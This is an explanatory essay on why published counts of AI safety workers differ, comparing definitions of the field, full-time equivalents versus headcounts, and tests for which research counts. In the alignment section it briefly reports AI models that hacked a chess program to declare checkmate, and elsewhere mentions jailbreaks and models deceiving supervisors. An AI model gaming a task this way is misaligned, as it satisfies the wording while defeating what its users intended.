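# Who counts as working on AI safety: how definitions change the headcount

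## What a count of AI safety workers measures, and why the totals differ

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about how wide a range of harms it covers, which is partly why they disagree about how many people work on it. Published totals since 2017 run from under 100 to "a few thousand". Some of that spread is real growth, but much of it comes from what each author decided to include.

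Several of the totals come from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Robert Wiblin wrote there in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on AI safety. Benjamin Hilton put the number at 300 in its 2022 article on AI risk, then changed it to 400 that December. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explained the 400 as an improved estimate of much the same group of people, so the change did not mean that the field had grown by a third.

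In September 2025, Stephen McAleese counted 1,100 people doing technical and other work at a list of organisations. 80,000 Hours' current article, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, puts the total at "a few thousand people", on the ground that the 1,100 covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives the same rough figure. Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a much smaller number but covers only four companies.

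| Date | Who | Total | What the number covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Wiblin, for 80,000 Hours | fewer than 100 | people working directly on making highly intelligent machines safe |
| 2022 | Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | 300 | people working directly on existential risk from AI |
| December 2022 | Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000) | the same, estimated again |
| September 2025 | McAleese | 1,100 | 600 full-time posts in technical work and 500 in non-technical work |
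| after September 2025 | 80,000 Hours | "a few thousand" | people working on major AI risks |
| February 2026 | Qureshi, for 80,000 Hours | "a few thousand" | people focused on the most important challenges from AI |
| March 2026 | Mint, reprinting Olson | 373 | safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI |

In its current article, 80,000 Hours compares the 1,100 with the old figure of 300, which was corrected to 400 in December 2022. This makes the field look 3.7 times as large as in 2022. With the corrected figure, which roughly matches McAleese's estimate for 2022, the ratio is 2.75.

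Nobody seems to have published a newer worldwide total as of early October 2026. On 1 October, LinkedIn reported that demand for AI safety hires had risen 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. That figure covers everything from technical research to policy-making and the safeguards in finished products, and it measures employers' demand, so it can't be used to update any row of the table.

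### The terms

AI ethics is research on the harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that no one is accountable for. A typical project might check whether software that sorts job applications ranks women below equally qualified men. Broad definitions of AI safety include this work, but narrow ones treat it as a related but separate field.

The narrow reading usually starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Qureshi gives two examples of how AI might cause this. Humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent systems, or a dangerous group could use such systems to gain and keep unprecedented power over everybody else. AI existential safety is the part of AI safety that aims to prevent these outcomes. Many authors speak instead of catastrophic risk,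 which covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not it is existential. A cyberattack that kills a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover from it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI models already fail at this in small ways. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which researchers asked AI models to win at chess, and some of the models hacked the chess program so that it declared checkmate, which met the request as worded but not as intended. People who work on alignment look for training methods that prevent this behavior and tests that catch it. Alignment is the best-known part of technical AI safety, which is research on AI systems themselves.

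Governance covers the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, including liability laws, outside audits of companies, companies' own safety policies, and treaties between states. Together with strategy research and advocacy, it makes up most of what authors call non-technical work. Taking part in the public debate about AI is a separate activity. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) sorts the participants into factions, including the effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and play down the safety concerns. No sensible count would include them as safety workers just because they take part in the debate.

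### Persons and full-time posts

Two of the totals in the table are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which the word "people" obscures. A headcount is the number of people who do an activity. FTEs measure working time, calculated as the hours people spend on the activity in a year divided by the hours in a normal full-time year. The standard source for both definitions is the *Frascati Manual* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which national statistical offices follow when they measure research and development.

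If a professor spends half her time on alignment, two doctoral students spend all of theirs, and an engineer helps one day a week, the headcount is 4 and the full-time-equivalent (FTE) figure is 0.5 + 2 + 0.2 = 2.7. A thousand academics who each spend a tenth of their time on AI safety make a headcount of 1,000 but an FTE figure of only 100. Both figures are valid, but the headcount is a better guide to how many people know the subject, and the FTE figure is a better guide to how much work gets done.

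Authors switch between full-time equivalents (FTE) and headcounts. Hilton gives his result as 400 FTE in the summary of his post and as "around 400 people" a few lines later. The two figures would match if everyone in the field worked on AI safety full time, but they differ where people divide their time, as they do in universities. A difference between one source's FTE total and another's headcount may therefore be due entirely to the unit.

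### Why people want the number

These totals have mainly been used to argue about where an extra person does the most good. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness, which means how few people or resources a problem has relative to its size. In 2017 Wiblin gave the risk from machine intelligence 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. He cared about neglectedness because the first people in a field can make the easiest and most useful discoveries, so the same person adds more to a small field than to a crowded one.

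If, for illustration, the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, *n*, then one more worker adds value in proportion to 1/*n*. A newcomer to a field of 400 would contribute 7.5 times as much as a newcomer to a field of 3,000. On this assumption, a broader definition of the field weakens the argument for adding workers by the same factor that it raises the count, and a narrower one strengthens it correspondingly.

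It is less clear whether that changes anyone's decision. Hilton thought the difference between 300 and 400 did not, since both numbers describe a highly neglected field, and he stopped after about two days of work because he expected more precision to be of little use. That seems right for a difference of a third, but it is harder to say the same of the difference between 400 and several thousand.

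The argument also needs a comparison, and authors have compared spending as well as headcounts. Wiblin estimated that the world spent $9 million on AI safety in 2017, over 100 times as much on speeding up AI development, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. Hilton's estimate for 2020 was about $50 million, against billions for making AI more capable. 80,000 Hours now uses the environmental field as its comparison, pointing out that the Nature Conservancy, one conservation charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That total presumably includes fundraisers and accountants, while several of the AI totals leave such jobs out. The environmental field is surely still much larger, but a like-for-like ratio would be smaller than the published one.

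Funders and job-seekers both want a headcount, but a total alone is of little use to them. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urges followers of 80,000 Hours to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She says that most of the work is badly understaffed, that funding is available for good projects, and that many organisations cannot grow because they cannot find the right people. If she is right, funders and applicants need a breakdown by kind of work. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter asked for a similar breakdown, one that separates people who work on misalignment (systems that pursue the wrong goals) from those who work on misuse by humans.

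Critics of AI companies also use the number to judge the companies' sincerity. The 373 safety staff in the table make up about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Olson's column contrasts this share with the companies' public statements about human welfare. Mint reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the estimate was too low, but that none supplied a better one.

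These users have different interests in the total, since a low one helps someone recruiting for the field and a high one helps a company under criticism. Either figure can still be right, but readers have reason to look at the inclusion rule (the stated test for who counts) before the result.

### Four choices behind any count

Anyone who counts AI safety workers has to decide which harms belong to the field, which research counts as work against those harms, which jobs count, and where to get the names. An invented example shows how each decision affects the total.

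A hypothetical university laboratory has ten people. Three researchers test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, can deceive the people who examine them. Two more train models to refuse dangerous requests, which also makes the models easier to sell. Another two measure discrimination in hiring software. A policy analyst writes about international rules for advanced AI, an engineer keeps the computers running, and a manager handles money and recruitment.

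| Rule, added to the ones above it | Who drops out | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any harm from AI, any relevant research, any job | nobody | 10 |
| existential risk only | the two who study hiring software | 8 |
| only work whose main purpose is to reduce that risk | the two who train models to refuse | 6 |
| no support jobs | the engineer and the manager | 4 |
| only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations | everyone, because the laboratory does not | 0 |

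Authors argue most openly about which harms to include, but that choice can change without notice. Hilton's 2022 estimate for 80,000 Hours was that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk. The current 80,000 Hours article repeats that figure but describes it as the number of people working on catastrophic risks, which is a wider category.

Counts differ in whether they select research by its purpose or its effect. Training a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe is ordinary product development, but it may well teach researchers something about controlling far more capable systems. A strict count leaves out the researchers on such a project because safety isn't its main purpose, while a lenient count includes them if the work helps. Hilton used the strict approach, counting only work aimed directly at existential risk.

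The choice of which jobs to count can change real totals greatly. In addition to his 400 direct workers, Hilton estimated, with great uncertainty, that another 800 people work in complementary roles, his term for jobs that support the direct work. Including them triples the total to 1,200. By contrast, a count of technical staff alone would also exclude the laboratory's policy analyst, leaving three people. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that measures of the AI workforce in general also often combine many roles with different skill requirements.

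The choice of source differs from the other three choices because it can include or exclude the whole laboratory at once. If the same ten people had called themselves a centre for AI safety, someone counting from a list of such centres might have copied the staff total from their website and included all ten, including those working on hiring software. Someone counting from published papers would probably find the seven researchers, miss the manager, and add co-authors at other universities. If the four people who meet the first three rules spend half their time teaching, they count as 2 FTE, whatever the source.

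The choice of source probably affects the real totals most in universities, where people can work on safety for years without belonging to anything with "safety" in its name. Before he made his 2025 list, McAleese guessed in an answer to Vaipan that academic work on AI safety had grown faster than the new organisations had, and that the true number could be much higher than his projection.

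## Choosing which harms define the field

Researchers define the harms that AI safety should prevent in three main ways. The narrowest definition includes only existential risk. A broader one, found in the safety policies of AI companies, covers severe risks from highly capable systems, such as help with making biological weapons, even if humanity would survive. The widest includes every harm that AI systems cause. For a headcount, the choice mainly affects whether people who work on AI ethics are counted.

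AI ethics and AI safety both grew partly out of earlier fields, including safety engineering and the ethics of technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates their emergence as organised fields to the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment and took its concern with existential risk from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI ethics came out of studies of how algorithms affect society and grew faster when systems already in use began to do visible harm.

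### Existential risk only

In his first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) used the narrowest definition of AI safety, defining it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He said that such work tends to look at AI's long-term impact, and he contrasted it with short-term problems such as AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. The exclusion makes sense because he was measuring how neglected the field was. An engineer who makes self-driving cars safer does useful work but doesn't reduce the shortage of people working on existential risk.

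The definition proved hard to apply. McAleese listed 10 researchers at CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown. A reader objected that CSET isn't focused on AI safety, and later said that well under 10 of its researchers were. McAleese kept the 10, partly because CSET had produced over 20 publications that year, about half related to AI governance. But his definition requires that work be meant to reduce existential risk, and a publication about AI governance can have another purpose.

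The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, has a more detailed rule. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers two kinds of research. One analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which research could reduce the risk. The other is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help humanity reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether the model could cause such a catastrophe in new situations.

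The institute also says that some work does not automatically count, including preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles and preventing racial discrimination by software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Such work can still qualify if the researchers have a coherent plan for generalising it and using it against existential risk.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call the narrow field "existential safety", which leaves "AI safety" for the wider one. They limit their report to human extinction because, they say, it is more concrete than other global catastrophes and people broadly agree that it matters. That scope is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's rule, which also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone trying to prevent a permanent worldwide dictatorship run with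 AI would count under the institute's rule, but would count under ARCHES only if the dictatorship risked human extinction.

Critch and Krueger see existential safety as connected to the rest of AI safety. In 2020, they thought the AI systems then in use were too limited to pose existential risks, but that solutions to present safety problems might carry over to more powerful systems. For example, a method that keeps today's autonomous vehicles from killing people might also work on a more capable system, or it might fail there and give people a false sense of security. They think finding out which methods carry over is an important research problem in itself.

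They extend this to AI ethics. Many people don't regard fairness, accountability and transparency as safety problems, because these often involve no direct physical danger. But if AI came to have a much greater impact worldwide, the ethics of how people govern it could become a matter of survival, just as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated research areas by how much they help with existential safety. He gave accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10, the same as interpretability, and fairness 6. Preference learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants, got 1, and so did research on keeping systems reliable when conditions change. He called the scores "entirely subjective", but he rated fairness so highly because he thought governments find it easier to demand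 something of AI companies if researchers have already shown that it is technically possible. He argued that fairness research makes AI governance in general more credible by showing that companies can meet a demand society already makes.

If Critch is right, someone who cares only about extinction could still count fairness researchers and leave out many people who work on robustness. So the choice of harm doesn't settle which topics count, at least for someone who judges work by its effect. Critch also thinks it's a mistake to use "AI safety" and "AI existential safety" as synonyms. In ordinary English, safety includes the safety of self-driving cars, and he expects that meaning to last.

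### Severe risks from highly capable systems

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will keep the risks from its most advanced models acceptably low. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the concept in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), these policies address catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and legislation now uses them as a point of reference.

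Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, find that the policies converge on a short list of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control over AI systems. A typical framework names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold above which the company has to take further precautions. Most frameworks have no such threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black users in housing or employment would not trigger those precautions.

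This definition covers more than existential risk, but it requires the harm to come from a highly capable system, which the existential definition need not do. Silva and Oduro mention a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Most frameworks would exclude such an algorithm, however many patients it affected, because it isn't an advanced general-purpose model.

NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; persuasion and manipulation; and "at-scale discrimination". It requires an independent committee to approve every model in its highest risk category, which includes all frontier models. Discrimination therefore gets no special treatment, although Silva and Oduro say that it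 leads to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. NVIDIA said that it was not developing any frontier models at the time.

The document does put discrimination on the same scale as other hazards. NVIDIA gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, which it calculates as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability),

where each of the three factors has a maximum of 4 and a hazard scores higher if it is harder to detect or predict. Suppose a hiring model discriminates often (4), with permanent effects that build up gradually (2 + 0.5), and that the fault is latent but uniform (2 + 1). Its score is 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30. A weapons hazard with a very low probability (1), permanent and instantaneous effects (2 + 2), and a latent, random fault (2 + 2) scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. These inputs are invented, but they show that discrimination can outrank a weapon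 of mass destruction under this formula. One reason is that the formula has no separate term for the number of people harmed.

One aim of Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) is that the company's products should not harm people, communities, organisations or wider society. Silva and Oduro report that the framework covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. In a post introducing the framework, Cohere said it was not focused on "speculative risks" and would deal with the practical problems of businesses and governments. Cohere's exception goes further than NVIDIA's because it changes the focus as well as adding an item to the list.

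Some official and sample documents cover more harms than most company policies. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework on METR's website, would have a company review risks to fundamental rights and society as well as to public health and security. Its examples include threats to freedom of expression and the concentration of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are failures of the AI system itself, and systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society. Silva and Oduro considered this scheme for their research but chose the companies' narrower definition because it determines when a company has to act.

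### All harms from AI

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. These harms include loss of control and bioterrorism, but also discrimination, hate speech, misinformation, loss of privacy, economic inequality, and the energy used to train models. They care about the boundary because it affects which projects get money, who collaborates, and which researchers governments listen to.

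Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin by distinguishing the concept of AI safety people profess from the one they apply. Many descriptions of AI safety sound as broad as the Safety Conception. For example, Wikipedia's entry defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would agree with that definition if asked. But when the same researchers decide what to read, fund or publish, they often treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal or outside the field.

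Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame two tendencies for this. One is to define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. The same Wikipedia entry also described the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. A 2024 paper on the field's culture by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described practitioners as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Some authors use the term "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a person can), which Harding and Kirk-Giannini interpret as a name for the same field that includes the narrow purpose in the name itself.

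The other tendency is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce them. Engineering methods suit much of AI safety, such as testing whether a model remains reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but requiring them would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the training of large models.

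Harding and Kirk-Giannini first describe how people use the concept of AI safety, then ask which concept would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's typical research programmes belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI does.

On the explanatory purpose, they argue that most technical AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep conceptual connection to catastrophe in particular. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. A definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions separates two problems with the same cause. They also regard several catastrophic risks as larger versions of harms that researchers already study, such as damage to democratic processes. A definition wider than theirs would also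 fail, because it would include projects that have no common aim.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities to judge how well different definitions serve a practical purpose. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. They add that a narrow definition would make it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

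They anticipate the objection that a wide field would neglect catastrophic risks. They answer that work on catastrophe would only lose its automatic priority, and that the wide community would still put it first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it has no more merit than other work, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

The practical half of the argument seems to me weaker than the explanatory half, so a neutral statement of the difficulty is useful. 

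Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the unrestricted community ranks projects purely by the harm they prevent. A community that managed this could hardly do worse than one with extra restrictions, but they don't show that a wide label would make real funders and researchers rank projects this way. People in a wide field can also follow fashion, or favour the harms that are easiest to measure. Specialisation has benefits too. Cardiology is part of medicine, and giving cardiologists their own departments doesn't harm patients.

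The explanatory argument is stronger, especially for anyone making a count. A defender of the narrow definition can still count interpretability research to the extent that it helps against existential risk, as the Future of Life Institute does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this requires the further premise that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones. In practice, the researchers who state this premise already accept the narrow definition. Two teams could run similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems in its paper would count, so a narrow headcount would partly measure how researchers introduce their work.

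### Whether the wide definition takes in too much

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their definition is so broad as to be trivial. It excludes research on whether people who have power through AI hold it legitimately, because that question isn't naturally about harm. It also excludes work on explaining decisions to the people they affect, if the purpose is understanding or redress, and work on accountability, if the main aim is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Optimistic work, such as designing new forms of political representation, is excluded too.

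These exclusions meet the objection that the definition is trivial, but they also rule out questions that many people in AI ethics study. Someone who adopted the Safety Conception in order to include AI ethics would leave out part of that field, and would have to separate fairness research that aims to reduce harm from fairness research that aims at justice. Few researchers describe their work in a way that makes this easy.

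The definition also includes people whom hardly anyone means when they ask how many work on AI safety. A researcher who makes model training use less electricity would count only if she wanted to cut emissions rather than the electricity bill. Researchers who work on collision avoidance in cars or filters for hate speech would also count. Such a total would be coherent but of little use to a funder who wanted to know whether enough people study deceptive models.

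A wide total can hide how few people work on one risk. Silva and Oduro's sample of conference papers includes 6,408 on safety or ethics, of which only 28 are mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Publishing the wide total with a breakdown by harm would solve this problem. It would also be compatible with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument, since they object to automatically ranking some harms first, not to counting them separately.

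### The dispute over whose harm matters

Some critics think the narrow definition reflects the interests of the people who wrote it. Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. Applying this to AI safety, they argue that the field's scope determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias, and that the harm AI does to Black people is treated as bias.

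Silva and Oduro rely partly on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the movement's intellectual roots go back to eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Silva and Oduro also cite Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as a community with shared commitments, methods and funding sources, for the observation that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, that technologists alone should not decide which risks and harms matter.

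The history of an idea can't show that it is false. If AI could cause human extinction, it would threaten everyone, whatever the first people to say so believed about intelligence. Lazar and Nelson's point doesn't depend on that history and is harder to dismiss, because any threshold for severe harm involves a value judgement.

Silva and Oduro go further and say that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The company frameworks suggest another explanation. Their thresholds are based on whether a model could contribute to a disaster such as an attack or a loss of control, so they miss harm that builds up through thousands of small decisions about loans, jobs or medical care, whoever suffers it. But people who already face discrimination are more likely to suffer such harm, so the result is much as Silva and Oduro describe, even if nobody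 intended it.

Defenders of the narrow definition reply that extinction differs in kind from other harms. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview that once humanity is extinct, the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Critch and Krueger give a reason to expect extinction risks in general to be neglected, quoting Jason Matheny's argument that someone who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible personal benefit and that policymakers rarely plan far ahead.

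This is a good reason to have specialists on extinction and to count them separately. It does not show that other harms fall outside AI safety, and some defenders of the narrow field do not claim that they do. Critch and Krueger say they left out other social issues to keep their report focused, and that they were not judging how important those issues are.

The dispute is sharpest over resources. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe what they call the Distraction Argument, which is that a focus on improbable but extreme risks takes money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people. On this view, justice for those people has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with. The opposing Scoping Argument is that AI ethics criticises whole social systems and makes recommendations,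 such as calls for "justice" or "inclusivity", that engineers can't easily build into a model even if they are right.

The Distraction Argument depends on the two fields competing for the same resources. Publication figures give it little support, since ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers in Silva and Oduro's sample from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. But ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, and conference papers don't measure influence on governments, where Silva and Oduro think much of the shift has happened.

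Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, as summarised in *Studying People to Study AI*, distinguish four ways researchers respond to the divide: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took the bridging approach in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people working on immediate problems and people working on distant ones have much to gain from each other, because how society handles present systems affects how well it can handle later ones.

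In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed replacing the division between "near-term" and "long-term" research, which they argued mixes up four separate questions: whether research concerns present or much more advanced AI, whether the effects are immediate or distant, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Neither label fits a project on mass surveillance by governments, for example, because it concerns existing technology and fairly certain effects, but those effects could be extreme and last for generations. Someone who recorded the four answers for each project could count the field under several definitions without reclassifying the projects.

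Sorting existing research by harm is harder than these proposals may suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the words used in AI ethics and AI safety papers. Ethics papers stand out for their attention to bias, fairness, labor conditions and the environment, which are mostly harms or the people affected by them. Safety papers stand out for methods such as circuit analysis, machine unlearning (making a model forget something it has learned) and monitoring a model's written reasoning. A paper about a method may not name the harm it is meant to prevent, and then whoever is counting has to guess.

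### The renamed institutes

Governments have also changed what they call AI safety. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a plan to evaluate biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination, among other subjects. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. If so, the announcement changed the institute's stated scope more than its staff's daily work.

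In a 2024 document that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, the US AI Safety Institute said it existed to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit emphasizes demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and includes checking foreign AI systems for back doors. Another of its new tasks, protecting American companies from foreign regulation that the department considers unnecessary, isn't AI safety work under any of the three definitions.

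Both governments moved towards the companies' definition, and both dropped the word "safety". A count that selects organisations by name would lose both institutes in 2025, even if every employee stayed and did the same work. The word "security" can also mislead. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) records one definition of AI safety as preventing unintentional harm to life or critical systems. Under that definition, stopping terrorists from using a chatbot to make a weapon would not be safety work, although it is central to both institutes and to nearly every company framework.

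### Five projects under the three definitions

The effect on a count is easiest to see with the same set of projects. Suppose that five teams of ten people each work on one of the following:

- measuring whether hiring software discriminates against women
- finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety rules
- testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon
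- studying whether models deceive the people who supervise them
- training a model on hospital records without exposing any patient's data

Whether some teams count depends on the details of their work. Silva and Oduro's rules put privacy-preserving training under ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a large language model under safety. A biological weapon might kill a few hundred people or threaten the whole species, so the existential definition covers only some tests for biological weapons risk. For these teams, the existential definition gives a headcount of 10 to 30, the severe-risk definition gives 30 under most company frameworks, and the all-harms definition gives 50.

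| Project | Existential risk only | Severe risks from highly capable systems | All harms from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring bias | no, unless it is part of a plan to reduce existential risk | no under most frameworks; NVIDIA and Cohere cover discrimination | yes |
| Jailbreaks | only if the aim is to reduce existential risk | yes, where they could give access to dangerous capabilities | yes |
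| Bioweapon evaluations | yes, if the weapon could threaten humanity's survival | yes | yes |
| Deceptive models | yes | yes, as part of loss of control | yes |
| Privacy of hospital records | no | no | yes |

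## Deciding whether a research project counts

People who agree that AI safety means reducing existential risk can still disagree about which research projects do that. Suppose a university group works out which parts of an X-ray led a model to diagnose pneumonia. The group wants doctors to trust the software and has not considered human extinction, but a similar method might one day help detect a deceptive model. Someone counting safety researchers could judge the group by its aim, by the technical content of its work, or by the work's likely effect.

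Under a test of stated aim, a project counts if its researchers say they want to reduce the risk. The X-ray group fails this test. Hilton mostly used this test in his estimate for 80,000 Hours, as he explained in the LessWrong version of his post, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He left out engineers who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. He also left out work on other risks from AI, although much of it seemed to him relevant to existential risk.

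Under a test of technical content, a project counts if its problem and methods bear on the risk, whatever the researchers' motives. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, used this test to look for "de facto" safety work in universities. One of his examples is Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which was working on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or AGI. The X-ray group might pass, depending on how closely its method resembles one that would work on a deceptive model.

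Under a test of expected effect, a project counts if, on balance, it makes the harm less likely. Funders presumably care most about this, but it requires a forecast, and even the direction of the effect can be unclear. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes ways in which safety research could make companies more likely to deploy a very powerful system. Without any safety research, weaker systems would be unprofitable because household robots would kill babies while cleaning. Some safety research might make AI systems look safe until a sudden jump in their abilities made them dangerous.

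Leech quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar example, a cleaning robot that throws away valuable objects because they are dusty. Nobody would want to buy such a robot, so its manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to solve part of the alignment problem before selling it. Leech adds that this work could also do harm if the methods used to control weak systems are themselves weak and the work speeds up the development of stronger systems.

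Aims are easier to check than effects, but researchers choose how to describe their own work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that researchers can present ordinary work as safety research to appeal to funders. They also think people tend to count anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research, even if it would look like a standard AI capabilities paper had someone else written it.

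### Four kinds of research on which the tests disagree

Interpretability research looks like the easiest kind to classify by content. Leech calls transparency, his term for much the same work, the most obvious example of research relevant to capabilities, the safety of present systems and the alignment of AGI. He notes that it was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

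Research on explaining AI decisions covers very different methods. A commenter on Leech's post, whom Leech addresses as Dan, was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics. He thought over 90% of this research had very little value for understanding how models work. Most of it, he said, produces an explanation after the fact to increase users' trust, often without measuring whether they trust the model more or whether they should. He made an exception for the "Circuits" research of Chris Olah and colleagues, which examines individual neurons and the connections between them.

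Dan's 90% is one practitioner's impression from several years ago, and the share has probably changed as work like Olah's has become more common. It still shows how much a content test depends on the level of detail. Counting everybody working on explanations would have given a total ten times as large as counting only the remaining 10%. The X-ray group would be in the larger total and probably not in the smaller one.

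Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to make it fail. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for treating it as a separate safety problem and for treating it as part of making AI more capable. A person who becomes more resistant to poison doesn't become more intelligent, so perhaps a model that becomes more resistant to attacks doesn't become more capable either. But unreliability is one reason companies have not deployed autonomous vehicles more widely, so making them more robust would also make them more useful.

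Commercial reliability work in general raises the same difficulty. Dan's colleagues had to build additional AI models to detect unusual images and to check that each scan showed the right body part. He thought every major company trying to deploy machine learning had similar problems and a strong incentive to solve them. These engineers don't count under a definition that requires the aim of reducing existential risk, but some of their methods might count under one based on the content of the work.

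Companies would have paid for the engineers' work anyway. That matters to someone deciding whether to fund more of it, but it isn't a reason to leave the work out of a count of existing effort. If the engineers' methods reduce existential risk, they make the problem less neglected, whatever the company's reason for hiring the engineers.

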